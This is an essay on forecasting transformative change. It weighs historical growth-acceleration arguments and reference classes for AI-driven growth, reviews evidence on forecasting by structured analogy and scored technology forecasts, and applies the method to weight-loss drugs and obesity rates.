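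In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reports fitting a version of Roodman's equation to population data up to 1700. The range for the exponent was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value that means no acceleration.

Paul Christiano thought population growth before 1700 offered a better test. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. Nobody thinks it grew that much, so growth must have sped up well before industry. But he agreed that the estimate for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is quite plausible and requires no acceleration. The evidence for a smooth curve between farming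 and industry therefore depends heavily on a very uncertain population estimate for the year 1.

Christiano still favours continuous acceleration, partly because a model with three eras has more parameters and should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thinks the three-era model fits poorly after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting several centuries needn't look like a neat sum of two growth rates, and that foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew for different reasons. For instance, foragers could not build up farms and herds, and farmers had to rely mostly on muscle, wind and wood. He adds that new crops from the Americas raised population after 1500. If potatoes account for even a sixth of the increase between 1700 and 1900, part of the apparent acceleration came from a one-time exchange of plants.

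Roodman accepts that growth may have sped up in episodes, and that these may all be in the past. But he objects that rejecting Kremer's exponent of 1 doesn't rule out an explosion, because any exponent above zero eventually produces one. Hanson's eras could also lead to extremely fast growth. If each is about a hundred times faster than the last, the economy might double in minutes or hours in the era after next. Garfinkel's criticism therefore weakens the evidence for both patterns, but it isn't evidence that growth will stay steady.

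### The 3% record

Other writers see history as a reason to expect steady growth. In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang point out that output per person in the world's leading economy has never had a trend growth rate above 3% a year. Steam, electricity, modern medicine, computers and the internet did not push it past that rate. They take this record as a baseline, and think we should expect AI to cause a large departure from it only if the evidence is strong.

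Ramani and Wang acknowledge that growth was once much closer to zero, but this is a bigger problem for their baseline than they allow. In De Long's figures, world income per person grew by about 0.1% a year between 1500 and 1800. Someone in 1800 could have noted that printing, ocean-going ships and the early steam engine had all failed to push growth much above that rate, and predicted that it would stay there. Over the next two centuries, that prediction would have been too low by a factor of more than ten. All the successful inventions Ramani and Wang consider also belong to Hanson's industrial era, so they aren't evidence of what happens when an era ends.

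On the other hand, the sceptic of 1800 would have been right in almost every earlier century. A rule that fails only once in thousands of years is good enough for most purposes, so people who expect an exception should have to explain why they expect it now.

Ramani and Wang also give a causal argument that doesn't depend on the 3% record. They think housing, health care and transport will hold growth back, much as human review has limited the gains from faster coding. That argument would be much weaker if robots became good at physical work.

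### Choosing the reference class

Forecasts can differ enormously even when forecasters agree on which past revolutions to count. Suppose there have been exactly two switches to faster growth, farming and industry, and the chance of another is constant. The table shows how the forecast depends on the unit over which that chance is constant.

| Unit | Past record | Chance of a switch in the next century |
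| --- | --- | --- |
| Centuries since foraging began | 2 switches in 20,000 centuries | 0.01% |
| Centuries since farming began | 1 switch in about 120 centuries | 0.8% |
| Doublings of the economy | 2 switches in 26 doublings | 41% |

The last figure assumes a doubling every 15 years. If growth falls to 2.5% a year, each doubling takes 28 years and the chance drops to 25%. We can't tell from the list of past revolutions which row to use. Counting doublings makes sense if larger economies produce more of the ideas that start a new era, as Hanson and Roodman both suppose. If the switches came from accidents, such as a change in climate or Britain's supply of coal, it makes more sense to count centuries.

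Davidson's report, also published by Coefficient Giving, shows the same problem with real data. Growth per person in the leading economies has been roughly constant over the last 150 years, but growth in world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000. Ramani and Wang start from the first fact and Roodman from the second, and neither makes an arithmetic error. Under the report's "ignorance perspective", if we don't trust any model of why growth rose and then levelled off, the large past rise is a reason to give another one some probability. That seems sensible, but it doesn't determine how much probability to give.

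People can also pick the reference class that gives the answer they want. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange from 2005, one participant complained that a critic had chosen the class of events that somebody had called unprecedented. The participant asked why the critic hadn't used predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. An outside view works best when someone else has already collected the cases for another purpose, as with the costs of building bridges, but no such list exists for revolutions in growth.

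Forecasters who look at causes instead still disagree. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares forecasts of AI's effect on growth. Acemoglu's figures imply that AI will add about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth for ten years, while the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth of 30% a year or more is possible. But these forecasts differ over things such as how many tasks machines will take over and how much cheaper those tasks will become. Researchers can check these assumptions against what machines do over the next few years, whereas the list of past revolutions will stay the same.

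## How well do forecasts by analogy perform?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of the next industrial revolution, but researchers have tested reasoning from past cases on smaller questions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team that was designing a course for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long it would take to prepare a proposal for the education ministry, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member with long experience in the field to recall similar projects. The man said that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The project took eight years. The man knew about the earlier projects when he made his first estimate, but he hadn't used that knowledge.

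In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) suspect that people who think of past cases usually stop at the first one that supports their forecast. They retell the story of American regulators who approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, relying only on the example of the Welsh port of Milford Haven. Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a tanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

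### Eight disputes

Green and Armstrong designed a procedure to make people search more widely for analogies. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and recruits experts. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes likenesses and differences, and rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10. The expert then matches each case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation. The administrator forecasts the outcome matched to the highest-rated case.

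To forecast the outcome of a hostile bid for a telephone company, one expert listed as analogies a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover, the highest-rated analogy, had gone through at about the price first offered, so the forecast was that the telephone company bid would do the same.

Green and Armstrong tried the procedure on eight real conflicts and disguised any whose outcome the experts might have known. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

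| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Athletes demanding 55% of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee contesting the downgrading of her job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer deciding how many new plants to build | 33 | 36 | 38 |
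| Plan to sell appliances through a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two countries disputing river water | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Unaided experts did little better than guessing. In a companion study, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), Green and Armstrong found that experts were barely more accurate than novices. High-confidence forecasts were also right less often than low-confidence ones, 28% of the time compared with 41%, according to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

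Experts who could think of only one similar case were right 38% of the time, and those who thought of two or more were right 56% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% when an expert had several cases and knew the closest one firsthand. The 60% figure is based on only 23 forecasts, fewer than three per conflict on average, so a few different answers would have changed it considerably. Experts with more years of experience in managing conflicts were no more accurate.

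The rule also did better than the experts who supplied the cases. In 22 instances, experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, and only 25% of those forecasts were right. Applying the rule to the same experts' cases gave the right answer 45% of the time. Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of pooling all the cases, and none was right more than 40% of the time. Listing several cases seems to help mainly because it turns up a better one, and averaging them may lose that advantage.

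Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, so those who used analogies may have differed from the others. They may have been more diligent, because the analogy questionnaire took more work and fewer people returned it. Still, the improvement appeared in seven of the eight conflicts, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Officials facing a real war have rarely used analogies systematically. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how Lyndon Johnson's advisers reasoned about Vietnam in 1965. Some cited Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, as proof that concessions lead to a larger war. Others cited Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. Khong thinks the Korean War had the most influence. It gave them reason to think that American troops could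 save South Vietnam, but also that attacking the North too hard might bring in China, as the advance into North Korea had in 1950. This helps explain why Johnson chose gradual bombing and ground troops rather than withdrawal or an all-out attack.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, had already pointed out that Vietnam differed from Korea, where the South had a stable government, the United Nations had backed its defence, and the North had openly invaded. Ball thought the French defeat in Vietnam was a better guide. His colleagues answered that the United States was far stronger than France and was not fighting to keep a colony. Both sides looked carefully for differences between the cases, but mostly when they disliked the analogy.

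Khong argues that analogies shaped officials' decisions and weren't just chosen afterwards to justify them. He points out that officials used the same comparisons in private as in public, and that the comparison with Korea explains why the intervention took the form it did. This is fairly persuasive, but one war isn't enough to establish how often analogies mislead. Ball also reasoned by analogy, and his forecast was much better.

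Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a remedy at Harvard and described it in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised officials to sort what they believe about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed before drawing any lesson. Officials should then list the similarities and differences with the present for each past case that comes to mind.

One of Neustadt and May's examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey had died, and tests showed that others there had caught a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. It was unclear whether the virus would spread beyond the camp or how severe it would be, but many officials presumed that it would behave like the 1918 virus. The government vaccinated over 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Neustadt and May recommend a question that Russell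 Alexander, a doctor, asked at the time: what new evidence should make the planners change course?

They supported their method with case histories, many of them failures, and did not compare the accuracy of forecasts made with and without it. Their advice is sensible, but there is much less evidence for its accuracy than for that of Green and Armstrong's procedure.

### From conflicts to technologies

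Analogies are unusually well suited to forecasting disputes because there have been thousands of strikes and takeovers, many people have taken part in several, and each ends in one of a few ways. Green and Armstrong's list of possible outcomes also didn't include dates. A forecast about a technology usually needs a date, the effects may take decades, and nobody alive experienced the Industrial Revolution, so the conditions that produced the 60% result can't be met for the largest questions about technology.

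The closest test on a technology is small. Litsiou, Polychronakis and colleagues (2019), in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, gave business students a disguised account of a European mission to another planet and asked what share of its five scientific aims it would achieve. The students chose from five ranges, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Of those working alone, 23% chose correctly without analogies and 27% with them. When students discussed their analogies in groups, 57% of the groups were right.

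These results are weaker than they look. The first two percentages are 12 right answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the apparent gain from analogies arose only because there were fewer students. The group result seems to be four groups out of seven. The same students also did all three tasks in order over about a week, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration.

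The procedure also can't correct a slanted question. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called the "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but thought they had carried it out badly. One difficulty is the word "alarm", because people looking for past alarms will tend to find scares that came to nothing, whereas they might start with the ozone layer if they were looking for past scientific warnings.

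### The railroad and the space programme

The most ambitious attempt to forecast a technology's social effects from those of an earlier one began in April 1962, when NASA gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences $181,000 to study the effects of space exploration. *Great (Unfulfilled) Expectations* (Coopersmith, 2008) describes the project. Raymond Bauer, the social psychologist behind it, asked the historian Bruce Mazlish to explore what could be learned about rockets from railroads. Mazlish recruited Fogel and other prominent historians, and their essays appeared in 1965 as *The Railroad and the Space Program*.

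The Academy hoped each author would infer a likely effect of space flight from an effect of the railroad. Most wrote about railroads and added a few paragraphs on space at the end, and one didn't add any. The economist Kenneth Boulding said these endings reminded him of the tributes to Marxism-Leninism in otherwise sensible Russian books. There wasn't enough money for the authors to meet and discuss their work.

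In his own essay, on method, Mazlish argued that a comparison was worth little if it matched only two isolated features. He thought it should treat the railroad as "a complex social invention", rest on detailed research and allow for change over time. He also argued that railroads had already altered people's sense of distance, so no later form of transport could surprise them in quite the same way. More research might not solve that problem.

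He ended with five generalisations:

- A social invention has complex results, and simple conclusions about it are suspect.
- There is usually another technology that could reach the same economic goal.
- Every such invention helps some areas and harms others.
- Its effects differ from one stage of its development to the next.
- A nation's "style" affects both how the invention emerges and what it does.

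Coopersmith thinks these have held up well. They probably have, but they are so broad that it is hard to imagine what could have refuted them. A forecaster can use them to decide what to look for, but they are almost no help in predicting what will happen.

Fogel argued that railroads had mostly done more cheaply what wagons and canals already did, whereas only a rocket could reach space. He therefore doubted that the space programme would transform transport, and expected its most important contribution to be knowledge gained from exploration. Coopersmith calls this the most accurate prediction in the book, and the most ignored. Fogel reached it by noticing how rockets differed from railroads. He also rejected the idea that railroads had mattered much through spin-offs in other industries, but about half of the $35 million NASA spent studying its own impact in its first decade went on technology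 transfer.

His other forecasts have a mixed record. He correctly predicted that rockets would not carry passengers between cities, but for the wrong reason. He expected supersonic airliners to be nearly as quick, and Concorde stopped flying in 2003. Satellites that carry messages, guide ships and track storms probably affect more people's daily lives than anything learned from exploration. Mazlish suggested that one of the largest effects might be a new way of seeing the Earth, and Coopersmith believes the environmental movement proved him right.

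At a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Sputnik, the historian Walter McDougall described a mood of disappointment. He wrote in *A Melancholic Space Age Anniversary* that people had achieved considerably less in space than many still expected in the 1970s. Coopersmith blamed the high cost of reaching orbit, which only governments and large companies could afford. Reusable rockets have since made launches much cheaper, and companies now operate thousands of satellites. Fogel and another contributor, Paul Cootner, had stressed that the railroad's full effect took decades to appear, so even fifty years may have been too soon to judge the effect of spaceflight.

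### Scored records of technology forecasts

Larger collections of forecasts allow a comparison between methods. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, written for Open Philanthropy, Mullins (2018) checked 435 predictions made at least ten years ahead in documents published between 1964 and 2000. She counted a forecast as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event occurred between 1997 and 2003.

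| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The remaining two groups are smaller, with 15 forecasts between them. Overall, 35% of the forecasts in the sample were successful. The study has no category for analogy, so it doesn't include a direct score for that method.

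The ranking is less certain than it looks, because each method's success rate comes from only a few documents. The figure for experts comes almost entirely from one 1964 report, which predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984, even though the bazooka, which is such a weapon, had existed since 1942. Success rates for documents that used quantitative trends ranged from 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% for a NASA study. Mullins also found that forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than ten-year forecasts. But her test allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine on a thirty-year one, which makes long forecasts easier to get right.

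An earlier study limited to technology, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), did find that forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. It tested nine attributes of a forecast, and only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical trends were best for predicting when. The 2013 study came out of a project that had checked about 300 forecasts. An extension of that project checked 1,055 and also found that forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter periods or were based on numerical trends.

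Accuracy also varies by field. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications (Albright, 2002, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*). Forecasts in those fields may have done better because the trends they could extrapolate were unusually steady.

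The oldest result, from Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), is the most relevant to judging how transformative a technology will be. Wise compared American predictions from that period with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Specific expertise made no difference to accuracy. Todd's recent scoring of AI forecasts compares groups of people, not methods, so it can't show whether forecasters who relied on historical comparisons did better.

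### An example: weight-loss drugs

This evidence supports a fairly simple procedure. The forecaster starts with a question that has a date and a measurable answer, and separates what is known, unclear and presumed. Before anyone makes a forecast, at least five people who know the field each list several past cases, noting how each is similar to and different from the present one. The forecaster then uses a rule chosen in advance to base the forecast on the outcome of the closest case, checks the timing against a numerical trend, and writes down what would change the answer. Experiments, mainly on conflicts, support listing cases and using a rule, and the scored records support using trends for timing. The rest is good practice that nobody seems to have tested as carefully.

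Semaglutide and similar drugs raise the question of whether fewer than 30% of American adults will have obesity in 2036, compared with about 40% in the early 2020s. People in a major trial lost about 15% of their weight in 16 months and regained much of it after stopping. It is unclear how many patients will take the drugs for years, though many people presume that patients would if the price fell.

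| Past case | Likeness to weight-loss drugs | Difference | Similarity | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood pressure pills | Work only while people take them | Patients can't see the benefit | 8 | Fewer than half of Americans with high blood pressure have it under control |
| Statins | Long-term use, and cheaper once patents expired | Patients can't see the benefit | 7 | Cholesterol fell, but many patients stopped |
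| Nicotine patches | Reduce a craving | People need them only for a while | 4 | Smoking fell a great deal, largely because of taxes, bans and changing attitudes |

The ratings are rough, and a proper forecast would need several experts. The rule bases the forecast on blood pressure pills, which are effective and cheap but left most of the problem of high blood pressure in place. The forecast is therefore that obesity will stay above 30%.

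Arithmetic supports the same conclusion. For the obesity rate to fall from 40% to 30%, a quarter of people with obesity must drop below a body mass index (BMI) of 30 and stay there, even if nobody new crosses that threshold. Well over a quarter would have to take the drugs, because a 15% weight loss takes someone with a BMI of 34 to about 29, but someone with a BMI of 40 only to 34. National surveys up to 2023 showed that the obesity rate was roughly flat, although much of the growth in prescriptions came later.

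The main reason to doubt the comparison with blood pressure drugs is that people can see themselves losing weight, which may keep them on the drugs longer than a drop in blood pressure they can't see. Semaglutide's main American patents expire in the early 2030s. If prices then fall sharply and most patients are still taking it three years after starting, the comparison will have failed on its most important point, and the forecast should change.
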